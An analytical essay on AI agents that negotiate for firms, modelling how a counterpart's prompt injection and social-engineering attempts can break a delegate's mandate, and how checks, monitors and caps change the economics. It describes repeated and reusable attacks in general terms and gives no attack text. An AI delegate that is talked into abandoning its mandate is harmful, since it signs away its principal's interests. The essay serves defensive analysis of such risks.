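# AI delegates that resist manipulation only some of the time, and what they are worth as commitments

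## Delegates, mandates and commitments that can fail

In delegated negotiation, one party sends an agent to bargain in its place. Lawyers, union officials and estate agents have long done this work, and firms have begun to give some of it to AI agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The principal is the person or organisation that sends the agent, the delegate is the AI agent, and the counterpart is the other party. The mandate is the delegate's instruction on what it may accept.

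A delegate does more than advise. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that once a firm authorises an LLM agent to negotiate, the agent's offers, concessions and acceptances directly determine the terms of the contract. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain for their users, says that users hand over authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome.

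A principal can gain from a delegate with no particular bargaining skill if the delegate cannot concede and the counterpart knows it. This advantage is unreliable with an AI delegate, because the counterpart may persuade or trick the delegate into abandoning its mandate. The principal's commitment then holds only with some probability.

### Why it pays to be unable to concede

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) started from the puzzle of where two bargainers will stop conceding. When both can gain from a deal, there is usually a range of terms that each would prefer to no deal. Wherever one tries to stand firm within that range, the other knows that the first would concede a little more rather than walk away, so neither has a natural place to stop.

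Schelling's answer was that a bargainer can give himself a reason to refuse. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who says he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so he really would refuse it. The buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more, because a seller who learns of the bet can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

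A principal can make the same commitment without the bet by giving an agent fixed instructions. In Schelling's example, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000, and the directors cannot meet again for months. He thought the relation between the US Congress and the executive worked in the same way. A government that negotiates under a law it cannot change in time has a firm position, whereas one that is free to seek the best available terms may end up conceding. The instructions have to be hard to change, and the other side has to see that they are, because otherwise the principal gives up flexibility without strengthening its position.

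Schelling also described how such commitments can fail. If both sides commit to incompatible positions, they deadlock. The seller of the house can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Or one side can persuade the other that its commitment does not apply to this case, or that it has miscalculated what it promised. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives a political example. The Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras ruled out any retreat on pensions and labour law in May 2015, but in July he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts and labour-market liberalisation. In Tatur's formal model of such weak commitments, an attempt to commit binds only with some probability. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* also models them formally, but there a commitment binds because conceding carries a penalty.

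AI agents might improve on all of these devices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that autonomous agents might serve as credible commitment devices, able to act on complicated conditions that would be hard to cover in a contract. It also warns that the same ability could enable extortion and brinkmanship and leave no way to back down in a crisis. Both claims depend on the agent sticking to its instructions.

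### A $10,000 example

In this invented example, a seller would accept as little as $40,000 for a used machine and a buyer would pay up to $50,000, so a sale creates $10,000 of gains from trade. Both know these figures. Without delegates, they would settle at $45,000 and gain $5,000 each. If they fail to agree (a breakdown), neither gains anything.

The seller now sends a delegate whose mandate is to accept nothing below $9,000 of the $10,000 gains, which means a price of at least $49,000. The share of the gains that the delegate insists on is called the demand, written *d*, so here *d* = 0.9. If the mandate is certain to hold and the buyer knows it, the buyer must choose between $1,000 and nothing, and a buyer who cares only about money takes the $1,000. The seller then gets $4,000 more than under the even split.

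Real buyers may care about more than money. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, note that people in experiments are very likely to reject offers of 20% or less. The buyer here gets 10%. In their own experiment, participants who could commit in advance mostly asked for about half, far less than theory predicts. A demand of $9,000 is therefore aggressive, but this example uses it because it makes the stakes easy to see.

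### Why an AI delegate holds only some of the time

Two probabilities describe how firm a delegate is. The hold rate, *q*, is the probability that the delegate keeps to its mandate through a whole negotiation. The breach rate, *p*, is the probability that a single manipulation attempt makes it leave the mandate. A delegate with a low breach rate can still have a low hold rate, because one negotiation can include many attempts. The hold rate is also lowered by unprovoked departures from the mandate, such as when the delegate misreads a figure.

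An LLM's output varies from run to run because it is usually chosen partly at random. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same delegate, given the same messages, can therefore refuse $5,000 in one run and take it in the next. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025 and that worked 50% of the time in testing with one fixed user request. OpenAI does not give the number of runs, and the attack targeted information in emails and did not involve bargaining, but it illustrates how one attack can both work and fail against the same target.

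A deeper cause is that the model receives both the mandate and the buyer's messages as text in a single input. This makes possible prompt injection, in which someone places text in a model's input and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction to obey. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens this to phishing, with the AI deceived instead of a person. In a negotiation, the buyer could put such text in a message or an attached document.

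Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs may never get an equally complete fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark which parts of the input come from outsiders, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markings as useful engineering that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

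*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in current designs. It argues that a model that represents all text in the same way cannot reliably recover where a given piece came from, that text from outsiders enters the same computation that determines what the model does next, and that no finite amount of training can cover the unlimited ways to express the same thing. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If the proof is right, nobody can guarantee a hold rate of 100% for a mandate that exists only as text in such a model. A negotiator mostly needs to know whether the actual rate is nearer 99% or 30%, and the proof does not settle that.

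Negotiation makes the separation harder still. A model that summarises documents can in principle treat everything in them as information, but a delegate has to respond to what the buyer tells it. A good delegate changes its view of the deal when it learns something new, but the set of terms it may accept should stay fixed. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. An honest buyer with a good reason would also offer a plausible story. A buyer who uses one to move the delegate off its fixed terms resembles Schelling's opponent, who argues a bargainer out of his commitment.

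Then there is repetition. David C warns that an attacker has endless ways to rephrase an attack that a filter has blocked. If every attempt is an independent draw, a delegate survives *n* attempts with probability

*q* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and a breach rate of 5% gives a hold rate of 95% after one attempt, about 60% after ten and about 36% after twenty.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it can fail in either direction. Suppose half of all delegates never give way and the other half give way on 10% of attempts. The average breach rate is still 5%, but about 56% of delegates now survive twenty attempts, because most of the weaker half fail and all of the others survive. However, an attacker who learns from each failure raises the breach rate with each attempt. Failed attempts also leave traces. David C recommends that operators watch for them as an early sign of an attack, and a seller who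 spots one can break off the talks. Only tests that repeat the attempts can show the net effect in current models.

### What happens when the mandate gives way

When a mandate fails, the seller's share of the gain depends on how it fails. In a release, the delegate drops the $49,000 floor or hands the decision back to the seller. The two sides then bargain as they ordinarily would and split the $10,000 gain evenly, so the seller receives $5,000. In a capture, the delegate gives the buyer what the buyer asks for. It signs at $40,000, and the buyer receives the whole gain.

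In this example, the seller loses nothing under release and $5,000 under capture, compared with sending no delegate. The share that the principal receives after a failure, written *b*, is 0.5 under release and 0 under capture. It can also fall between these values. For example, if a delegate lets slip that the seller would accept as little as $40,000 but agrees to nothing, the seller can still negotiate, but from a weaker position.

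In Schelling's examples, commitments mostly fail because the person who made them is released. When the third party cancels the buyer's bet on the house, the range of possible prices returns to what it was before. Security specialists tend to start from capture, where an outsider takes control of the delegate. David C describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can induce to use its privileges on his behalf. He says the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For a delegate with authority to sign, that would be a contract on the buyer's terms.

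One remedy is to enforce the limit outside the model, with an ordinary program that blocks any contract priced below $49,000, whatever the buyer has talked the delegate into. David C recommends safeguards of this sort, and OpenAI gives the example of a system that caps the refunds a customer-service agent can grant. Such a check would make the mandate hold on price, provided nobody can talk the seller's staff into switching it off. A seller who wants some room to retreat could set the check at $45,000 instead. The delegate might then still abandon its demand, but *b* could not fall below 0.5 on price. Other terms are harder to protect. The buyer could win much of the $9,000 back through late payment, a longer warranty or free spare parts, and a program can check only the terms the seller thought to write down.

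### An unreliable commitment is not a random threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) also studied threats that deliberately involve chance, which an imperfect delegate superficially resembles. He considered someone whose only available threat would badly hurt both sides. Suppose the opponent gains 1 by defying the threat unpunished, loses *X* if punished, and gets 0 by complying. A threat to punish with probability π deters a rational opponent if (1 − π) − π*X* < 0, or π > 1/(1 + *X*). With *X* = 4, any probability above 20% is enough.

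The threatener has a reason to stop there, since the threat may still fail because he has misjudged the opponent or the message has not arrived. Suppose the threat fails with probability 10%, and he gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 20 if he carries out the punishment. Threatening certain punishment then has an expected value of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so he should not do it. Threatening punishment with a probability of just over 20% has an expected value of about 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

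In that calculation the threatener chooses the odds, and keeps them low to protect himself. The seller in the $10,000 example did not choose the delegate's hold rate and, facing a buyer who would otherwise concede, would like it to be 1. The opponent's options also differ. Schelling's purest case is a box containing a roulette wheel that might start a war on any given day, at odds everyone knows, and that its owner cannot stop. The opponent can end the risk only by complying. A buyer facing an AI delegate can try to lower the hold rate by attacking the delegate, without conceding anything. Schelling's threatener merely escapes a punishment when the wheel comes up harmless, but a seller whose delegate gives way may lose everything the delegate had authority to sign away.

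So the delegate's value depends partly on what the buyer chooses to do. How much is a delegate with a given hold rate worth to the seller, once the buyer knows that it may give way? When would the buyer rather pay to try to manipulate the delegate than concede the $4,000 between the even split and the seller's demand? If the buyer sends a delegate too, and each side tries to manipulate the other's, is either side better off than with no delegates?

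## What one delegate is worth when it holds only some of the time

Suppose that both sides in the $10,000 example know the delegate's hold rate, and that nothing the buyer does can change it. The seller receives its demand, *d*, with probability *q*, and *b* if the delegate fails. As long as the two sides reach a deal in either case, the seller's expected share of the gains is

*V* = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*b*

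This is an illustrative calculation, not a published result. With a $9,000 demand and a hold rate of 30%, a delegate that fails by release earns the seller an average of 0.3 × $9,000 + 0.7 × $5,000 = $6,200. If it fails by capture, the average is only 0.3 × $9,000 = $2,700. The seller could have had $5,000 without a delegate, so at this hold rate using one brings an average gain of $1,200 if it fails by release and an average loss of $2,300 if it fails by capture.

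### How reliable the delegate has to be

A delegate is worth sending if *V* is more than half. When *b* is no more than 0.5, this requires

*q* > (0.5 − *b*) / (*d* − *b*)

Under release, the seller loses nothing when the delegate fails, so the right-hand side is zero and the delegate helps at any positive hold rate. Under capture, it helps only if the hold rate exceeds 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. If a failure leaves the seller with a quarter of the gains, the break-even rate is about 38%.

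A delegate that leaks information can lose its user as much as a captured one, even if it signs nothing. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, the simulated counterpart is not told the agent's limit at the start. If the agent discloses it, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and refuses to move, so the agent's user gets none of the surplus. If the agent reveals only a weakness, such as a deadline, the counterpart concedes at most half of the surplus. This counterpart is deliberately harsher than current LLM negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit even when they have it, so a leak may do less harm in practice.

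### Open offers and expiring offers

The formula assumes an open offer, meaning that the buyer can still take the seller's terms after failing to manipulate the delegate. The buyer loses nothing by trying, so he always tries. If the delegate gives way, he gets better terms, and if it holds, he still accepts the $1,000.

With an open offer, the seller should demand nearly everything, since a buyer who cares only about money will accept whatever is left once manipulation fails. Setting *d* = 1 gives an expected share of *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*. At a hold rate of 30%, that share is worth $6,500 under release and $3,000 under capture.

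Now suppose that the offer expires if the buyer refuses it, and that he has to decide before he knows whether the delegate will give way. If he refuses and the delegate holds, there is no deal. Accepting gives him 1 − *d* for certain. Refusing gives him 1 − *b* with probability 1 − *q*, and otherwise nothing. He therefore accepts only if

1 − *d* ≥ (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*), or *d* ≤ 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

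The right-hand side of the second inequality is the largest demand the delegate can sustain. It equals *q* under capture and (1 + *q*)/2 under release. At a hold rate of 30%, the seller can ask for up to $3,000 if the delegate fails by capture and up to $6,500 if it fails by release.

A $9,000 demand is too high in both cases. The buyer would turn down a guaranteed $1,000 for a gamble worth an average of $3,500 under release or $7,000 under capture. The talks would break down 30% of the time. The seller would average $3,500 under release, which is less than it would get with no delegate, and nothing under capture. The buyer would accept a $9,000 demand only if the delegate held at least 80% of the time under release or 90% under capture.

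The table gives the seller's average receipts, assuming that a buyer who is indifferent accepts.

| Hold rate | How the delegate fails | $9,000 demand, open offer | $9,000 demand, expiring offer | Best demand, either kind of offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Release | $6,200 | $3,500 | $6,500 |
| 30% | Capture | $2,700 | $0 | $3,000 |
| 60% | Release | $7,400 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| 60% | Capture | $5,400 | $0 | $6,000 |
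| 90% | Release | $8,600 | $9,000 | $9,500 |
| 90% | Capture | $8,100 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

The last column is the same for both kinds of offer because 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) equals *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*. The buyer can always gamble on the delegate's failure, which is worth (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) to him, so the seller cannot push him below that amount. If the seller chooses the best demand, the two sides always reach a deal, and the seller gets the rest.

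*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) finds the same logic for commitments that never fail. In its one-round model, both sides can commit to a minimum share at a small cost, and then one side proposes a split. The proposer has no reason to commit, because he can choose what to propose. The responder commits to the largest share that still leaves the proposer as well off as he would be with no agreement. An unreliable delegate gives the buyer a better fallback than no agreement, so the seller has to leave the buyer more.

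In Schelling's model of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a given chance of a large punishment is substantially equivalent to the certainty of a proportionally smaller one. Similarly, an open offer here gives the seller a chance of getting the whole $10,000, and an expiring offer turns that chance into a smaller but certain sum. The buyer also accepts the expiring offer straight away, without trying to manipulate the delegate.

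A seller might therefore instruct the delegate to withdraw its offer after any reply other than acceptance. But the buyer can try to talk the delegate out of this instruction too, so an ordinary program that ends the talks would enforce it better. The buyer must also believe that the seller won't reopen the talks the next day.

### A seller who dislikes risk

The two kinds of offer are worth the same on average, but a risk-averse seller, which prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average, would choose the expiring one. Suppose the seller's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money it gets, and the delegate has a hold rate of 60% and fails by capture. An open offer at the maximum demand gives the seller a 60% chance of $10,000 and a 40% chance of nothing. The average is $6,000, but this seller would be just as happy with a certain $3,600, since 0.6 × √10,000 = √3,600.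 It would do better to negotiate without the delegate and take $5,000. With an expiring offer, the same delegate brings in $6,000 for certain.

For this seller, the break-even hold rate with an open offer at the maximum demand rises from 50% to about 71%. But under release, even a very cautious seller can send the delegate, because the worst outcome of an open offer is the $5,000 that the seller would have received anyway.

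Cautious people may also gain more from a delegate, because they do worse without one. Rasmusen (2020) models two bargainers who each choose how tough to be, where toughness always creates some risk of breakdown. Two similar players split the gains evenly, but a more risk-averse player gets a smaller share. Suppose a cautious seller would get $4,000 in ordinary bargaining. With release and the best demand, a delegate with a 30% hold rate adds 30% of what the seller would otherwise have conceded. That is $1,800 for this seller, compared with $1,500 for one who would have got an even split.

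The buyer may dislike risk too. Suppose his satisfaction also grows with the square root of money, and the delegate holds 30% of the time and fails by release. He will then accept an expiring demand of up to $7,550, because turning it down is a gamble worth only $2,450 to him. In that case, an expiring offer is better for the seller even on average.

### When someone is wrong about the hold rate

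So far both sides have known *q*. In his essay on bargaining, however, Schelling observed that neither party is usually entirely sure how strong a commitment is.

If the offer stays open, the buyer loses nothing by trying to manipulate the delegate, so he tries whether he thinks it is strong or weak. His beliefs therefore hardly matter, and the seller's revenue depends on how often the delegate actually holds. If the offer expires, the outcome depends almost entirely on the buyer's beliefs, because he must decide whether to accept before he has tested the delegate.

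If the seller's delegate fails by capture and holds 80% of the time, the seller demands $8,000. A buyer who thinks it holds only 60% of the time refuses, because a 40% chance of $10,000 looks better than a certain $2,000. In fact, the talks break down 80% of the time and he captures the delegate the other 20%, so he averages $2,000, the same as if he had accepted. The seller gets nothing in either case, and so loses the $8,000 that the buyer's acceptance would have brought.

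A seller benefits when the buyer thinks the delegate is stronger than it is. A buyer who believes the delegate holds 90% of the time will accept a demand of $9,000, even if it would have given way at the first attempt. Every seller therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and a sensible buyer will want evidence. But a seller who lets outsiders attack a copy of the delegate to prove its strength may teach them which attacks work. Schelling similarly pointed out that demonstrating a weapon to an adversary may help him prepare a defence against it.

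The seller can also be wrong about the hold rate. Suppose it believes the rate is 80%, but the buyer knows it is 70%. The seller makes an expiring demand of $8,000, and the buyer refuses because a 30% chance of $10,000 is worth more on average than a certain $2,000. Under capture the seller gets nothing, when it could have asked for $7,000 and got it. Had it underestimated the rate at 60%, it would have asked for $6,000 and lost only $1,000. The overconfident seller does only a little better under release, where it would demand $9,000, be refused, and average $1,500, when it could have had $8,500.

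Overconfidence does less damage with an open offer. If the seller believes its delegate holds 70% of the time but it actually holds only 50% of the time, a $9,000 demand under capture brings in $4,500 on average instead of the expected $6,300. The seller should have negotiated for itself, but sending the delegate loses it only $500 on average.

Because these losses are uneven, a seller making an expiring offer has reason to ask for less. Suppose the delegate fails by capture, and the seller knows only that the buyer's estimate of the hold rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 60% and 80%. A demand of $7,000 succeeds half the time and brings in $3,500 on average. A demand of $6,000 always succeeds, and no higher demand brings in more on average. The seller should therefore base its demand on the lowest estimate the buyer might plausibly have, even if the seller is confident that the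 delegate holds more often than that.

### Is a commitment that can fail still a commitment?

A sceptic might say that a mandate the delegate may abandon is no commitment, because a buyer who knows this will wait for the delegate to give way. Schelling's work gives this objection some force. He argued that someone making a threat must usually say that he *will* act. If he says only that he *may*, he admits that he has kept the power to decide, and his opponent can expect him to back down.

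However, the seller doesn't decide whether the delegate gives way, any more than the owner of Schelling's roulette-wheel box decides whether it goes off. Schelling criticised the idea that a trip wire either works or does not as "mistaking two simple extremes for a more complicated range of probabilities". In the machine example, waiting for the delegate to give way is a gamble with a known value. If the delegate holds, the buyer pays the full demand if the offer is still open and loses the deal if it has expired.

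Commitments between people are often uncertain in this way too. Tatur suggests that a contract meant to bind a bargainer may turn out to be unenforceable, or that breaking one's word may do harm only if the right third party sees it. His model gives a stronger result than the arithmetic above. If only one side has any chance of being committed, and the model adds a technical assumption about occasional mistakes, that side gets its best possible price however small the chance is. But a bargainer in Tatur's model whose commitment fails can still insist on its price, and the other side cannot see the failure. A captured delegate has already signed on the buyer's terms, so the result doesn't apply to it.

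Schaumburg and Tambalotti studied a similar problem in monetary policy. They modelled a central bank that makes the best plan it can but abandons it with a fixed probability that the public knows, and found that most of the gains from commitment come at relatively low levels of credibility. This supports the general point that partial commitment has value, but a seller shouldn't expect the same pattern. In the machine example, each extra percentage point of *q* adds the same amount to the best expected share, and under capture a delegate with a hold rate below 50% is worse than no delegate.

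The sceptic has a stronger case when the seller can take the decision back. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of how a user's presence changes an agent's negotiating, includes an exchange over how to split $100. The user had authorised the agent to give the other side at most $42. The other side, which had already gone back on tentative deals at $40 and $41, asked for $43. The agent asked its user, who told it to try $42 once more and then accept $43, so nobody had to trick the agent into exceeding its limit.

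That retreat cost only a dollar, but a buyer who expects the delegate to consult the seller has less reason to fear that a refusal will end the talks. An offer that was supposed to expire then works more like an ordinary bargaining offer. Some of the commitment can still survive. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, by Bester and Sákovics, models a seller whose intermediary can interrupt the talks with the buyer to renegotiate its own instructions. Renegotiation takes time, and this delay preserves part of the commitment. In the model, the seller always gains from delegating when the players are patient enough. An AI delegate that can message its owner in seconds may have much less of this protection.

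The arithmetic also assumes that the hold rate, *q*, stays the same whatever the seller demands. Dutta drops the equivalent assumption for human bargainers. In that model, bargainers lose more by conceding the further they back down, so the strength of a commitment depends on both sides' demands. An AI delegate might defend $6,500 more or less reliably than $9,000, so sellers would need to test the delegate at the price they plan to demand. *q* would also change if the buyer could lower it by spending more on manipulation.

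## When the counterpart pays to manipulate the delegate instead of conceding

A buyer who can keep trying chooses how many attempts the delegate has to withstand, so the hold rate is partly up to him. Each attempt costs him staff time or computing, and he will continue only while another attempt is worth more to him than it costs. The illustrative calculations below use the $10,000 example and a buyer who has no delegate for the seller to attack in return.

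Let *c* be the cost of one attempt and *p* the breach rate, and suppose the offer stays open however many attempts fail. A successful attempt raises his share from 1 − *d* to 1 − *b*, a gain of *d* − *b*. Another attempt is therefore worth making whenever

*p*(*d* − *b*) > *c*

Suppose the delegate demands $9,000, fails by capture and gives way to 0.2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $5. An attempt is then worth 0.002 × $9,000 = $18 on average, so the buyer makes one. If it fails and attempts are independent, another is worth just as much, because he already knew the breach rate and has learned nothing about the next attempt. He therefore keeps trying until the delegate gives way, which takes 500 attempts and $2,500 on average.

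If an attempt to manipulate the delegate costs more than it is worth, the buyer never makes one and the delegate always holds. The same delegate can therefore have a hold rate of 100% or zero, depending on whether the buyer has a reason to attack it. The seller partly controls this, because a larger demand gives the buyer more to gain from manipulation.

### The largest demand the buyer leaves alone

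The buyer has no reason to attack as long as

*d* ≤ *b* + *c*/*p*

The last term, *c*/*p*, is the average cost of breaking the delegate. The seller can ask for that much on top of what it would receive after a failure. If an attempt costs $5 and the breach rate is 0.2%, the seller can ask for $2,500 under capture and $7,500 under release. The table shows how these figures change with the breach rate at $5 an attempt.

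| Breach rate | Average cost of breaking the delegate | Largest unattacked demand, capture | Largest unattacked demand, release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $100 | $5,100 |
| 1% | $500 | $500 | $5,500 |
| 0.2% | $2,500 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.05% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Demanding more than $2,500 only hurts the seller. If the delegate demands $9,000 and has a breach rate of 0.2%, the buyer manipulates it until it gives in, which costs him $2,500 on average. He then takes the whole $10,000, for an average net of $7,500, and the seller gets nothing. The buyer would also net $7,500 by accepting a demand of $2,500, but the seller would then receive the $2,500 that is otherwise wasted on manipulation.

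Under capture, the delegate beats the even split only if breaking it costs more than $5,000 on average. Under release, any cost helps. A seller with a capturable delegate can get the prices in the better column by having an ordinary program block any contract below $45,000.

Even a very low breach rate may not protect a delegate, because manipulation attempts can be very cheap. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of attacks on AI trading agents, puts the cost of generating a false news item with an LLM at less than one cent. At one cent an attempt, a delegate with a breach rate of 0.2% costs $5 on average to break. To raise that cost to $2,500, the seller would need a breach rate of four in a million.

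The buyer may also be able to reuse an attack. Suppose one that he finds works every time on any delegate that runs on the same model. If he spends $2,500 finding it and plans to buy ten machines, the attack costs him $250 a machine, and he will use it against any demand above $250. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers attacks on models' general safeguards rather than on negotiation mandates. It estimates the cost of finding a widely reusable break at $164 for Grok 4.5 and at more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where it found none.

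A seller can raise the cost of an attack by adding checks that it must also get past. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) calculates that when defences fail independently, the number of attacks needed to get through grows exponentially with the number of defences. If each check fails 5% of the time and an attempt costs $5, getting past one check costs $100 on average, two cost $2,000, and three cost $40,000. But if the second check is a language model that reads the same messages as the first, the same manipulation may work on both, and the second check then adds much less to the cost than in this example.

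### A buyer who does not know whether the delegate can break

The all-or-nothing result depends on the buyer knowing the breach rate. In practice he may be unsure, in which case he learns from each failed attempt. Suppose that 40% of delegates never give way, the other 60% give way on 5% of attempts, and the buyer cannot tell which kind he faces. The delegate demands the full $10,000 and, if it gives way, fails by capture. Each attempt costs the buyer $50.

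The first attempt is worth 0.6 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $300. After 20 failures, the probability that the delegate is breakable has fallen from 60% to about 35%, and another attempt is worth about $175. After 50 failures, the probability is 10.3% and another attempt is worth about $52, so the buyer tries again. After 51, the probability is 9.9% and another attempt is worth about $49, which is less than it costs, so he gives up and accepts the seller's terms.

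The hold rate is then

*q* = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95⁵¹ ≈ 44%

Unbreakable delegates account for 40 of these 44 points. The other four come from breakable delegates that the buyer gave up on too early, mistaking them for unbreakable ones. This happens with about 7% of breakable delegates.

This is how learning restores part of the commitment. A buyer who knew that the delegate gave way 5% of the time would treat 51 failures as bad luck and keep going. A buyer who is unsure treats them as evidence that he is wasting his money. If *u* is the share of unbreakable delegates, the overall hold rate is roughly

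*q* ≈ *u* / (1 − *c*/(*p*(*d* − *b*)))

where *p* is the breach rate of the breakable kind. It is always at least *u*, and it rises as attempts become more expensive.

The buyer still makes more attempts when the demand is larger, because it has more to gain and takes longer to give up. The table uses the same delegates and $50 cost.

| Demand | Failures before the buyer gives up | Hold rate | Seller's average receipts under capture |
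|---|---|---|---|
| $1,666 | No attempts | 100% | $1,666 |
| $2,500 | 16 | 66% | $1,660 |
| $5,000 | 35 | 50% | $2,498 |
| $10,000 | 51 | 44% | $4,439 |

The seller's realistic options are to ask for about $1,670, so that the buyer leaves the delegate alone, or to ask for everything and accept that the buyer will attack. A demand in between, such as $2,500, provokes an attack without bringing in enough extra money to make up for it.

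Even the best of these options is worse for the seller than no delegate. At the maximum demand, the buyer makes about 32 attempts on average and spends about $1,580 on them. He nets about $3,990, while the seller averages $4,439. Both would have done better with the even split. Under capture, the seller would break even only if slightly more than 45% of delegates were unbreakable. Under release, the buyer has only $5,000 to gain from breaking the delegate, so he gives up after 35 failures and the seller averages about $7,500.

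Tests of language models have found differences of this kind between targets. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that as attempts increase, the probability that they all fail can shrink much more slowly when averaged over many targets than for a single target, because a few very resistant targets come to dominate the average. Its data on attacks on frontier AI systems using 159 harmful requests fit this pattern, but its data for a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, did not. The variation was between requests rather than delegates, so it supports the general idea but not the 40% figure.

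A buyer who also learns from his failures how to attack better may persist well beyond 51 attempts. Publishing a reliable breach rate for the delegate removes the doubt that protected the weaker delegates.

### Caps, charges and penalties

A seller, or a platform that hosts negotiations, can also limit or discourage the buyer's attacks by capping the number of attempts, charging for each message, or penalizing detected attempts. The examples below again use the delegate with a known breach rate of 0.2%, an attempt cost of $5 and failure by capture.

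With a cap on attempts, the buyer still attacks any demand above $2,500, but he may run out of attempts before the delegate yields. If the cap is 100, the delegate holds out with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, so a $9,000 demand brings in about $7,370 on average. Without a cap, it would bring in nothing. The demand earns more than the even split only if the cap is at most 293 attempts, or at most 11 if the breach rate is 5%.

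When attempts are capped, the seller again does best with either a demand low enough to avoid an attack or a very high one. With a cap of 100 attempts, a demand of $3,000 leads to an attack and earns the seller $2,456 on average, less than the $2,500 available without an attack. A demand of $10,000 also leads to 100 attempts but earns $8,186 on average.

An ordinary program can easily enforce a cap, but messages are easier to cap than manipulation attempts. A buyer can put several attempts into one long document or come back under another name. A cap of 11 messages might also stop an honest buyer from sorting out delivery dates and a warranty.

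A charge per message, by contrast, moves the threshold. To deter the buyer from attacking a $9,000 demand, each attempt has to cost 0.002 × $9,000 = $18 in total, so the seller would have to add $13 to the $5 the buyer already pays. An honest buyer who sends 20 messages would then pay $260 in charges. With a breach rate of 5%, the charge would have to be $445 a message, which few honest buyers would accept. The seller can't solve this by refunding the charges when the parties sign, because a successful attack also ends in a signed contract.

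A fine can target attackers more precisely than a charge on every message. If a monitor catches a share *m* of manipulation attempts and the buyer pays a fine *F* for each one caught, the average cost of an attempt rises from *c* to *c* + *mF*. Catching 2% of attempts and fining the buyer $650 adds an average of $13 per attempt, the same as the charge. If the monitor wrongly flags one honest message in a thousand, an honest buyer who sends 20 messages pays an average of $13 in fines, compared with $260 under the charge. But the fine is difficult to collect without a deposit or an agreement signed in advance.

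Breaking off the talks needs no such agreement. Suppose that in 2% of attempts the delegate holds and a program spots the attack and ends the negotiation for good. By attacking, the buyer now risks the share that he could have had by accepting. His attack is worth making only if

*p*(*d* − *b*) > *c* + *m*(1 − *d*)

With these numbers, the largest demand the delegate can make without the buyer trying to manipulate it rises from $2,500 to about $9,300. The monitor has this much effect even though it misses 98% of attempts, because the buyer needs 500 attempts on average to succeed and the monitor will usually catch him within the first 50 or so.

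The threat weakens as the demand approaches $10,000, because the buyer then has almost nothing to lose. If the seller asked for the full $10,000, the buyer would attack. The program would end the talks about 91% of the time and the delegate would give way the other 9%, so the seller would get nothing either way. False alarms also cost more than they do with a fine. If the program wrongly flags one honest message in a thousand, there is about a 2% chance that a false alarm in a 20-message negotiation will cost both sides the whole sale. As with an expiring offer, the threat works only if the buyer believes that the seller won't reopen the talks.

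### Published models of attack and defence spending

Economists have modelled attack and defence in computer security for more than two decades, though not with negotiation in mind. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models only the defender. A firm's expected loss is the probability of an attack multiplied by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the damage it would do. The firm can spend to make success less likely, with diminishing returns, but it cannot affect whether an attack comes. For two families of functions linking spending to the probability of a breach, the firm should never spend more than about 37% (1/*e*) of the loss it would expect without new spending.

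Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information is not always worth protecting. In one of the two families, extra security does very little for a system that is almost certain to be breached. With a potential loss of $400,000 and one choice of parameters, spending is worthwhile only when the initial probability of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. The 37% limit assumes that new security has no fixed cost, and Gordon and Loeb do not apply the model to catastrophic losses.

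The limit applies poorly to delegates, because the model holds the probability of an attack fixed. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that arrive in random bursts, but a buyer attacks when the seller's demand and the delegate's weakness make it worthwhile.

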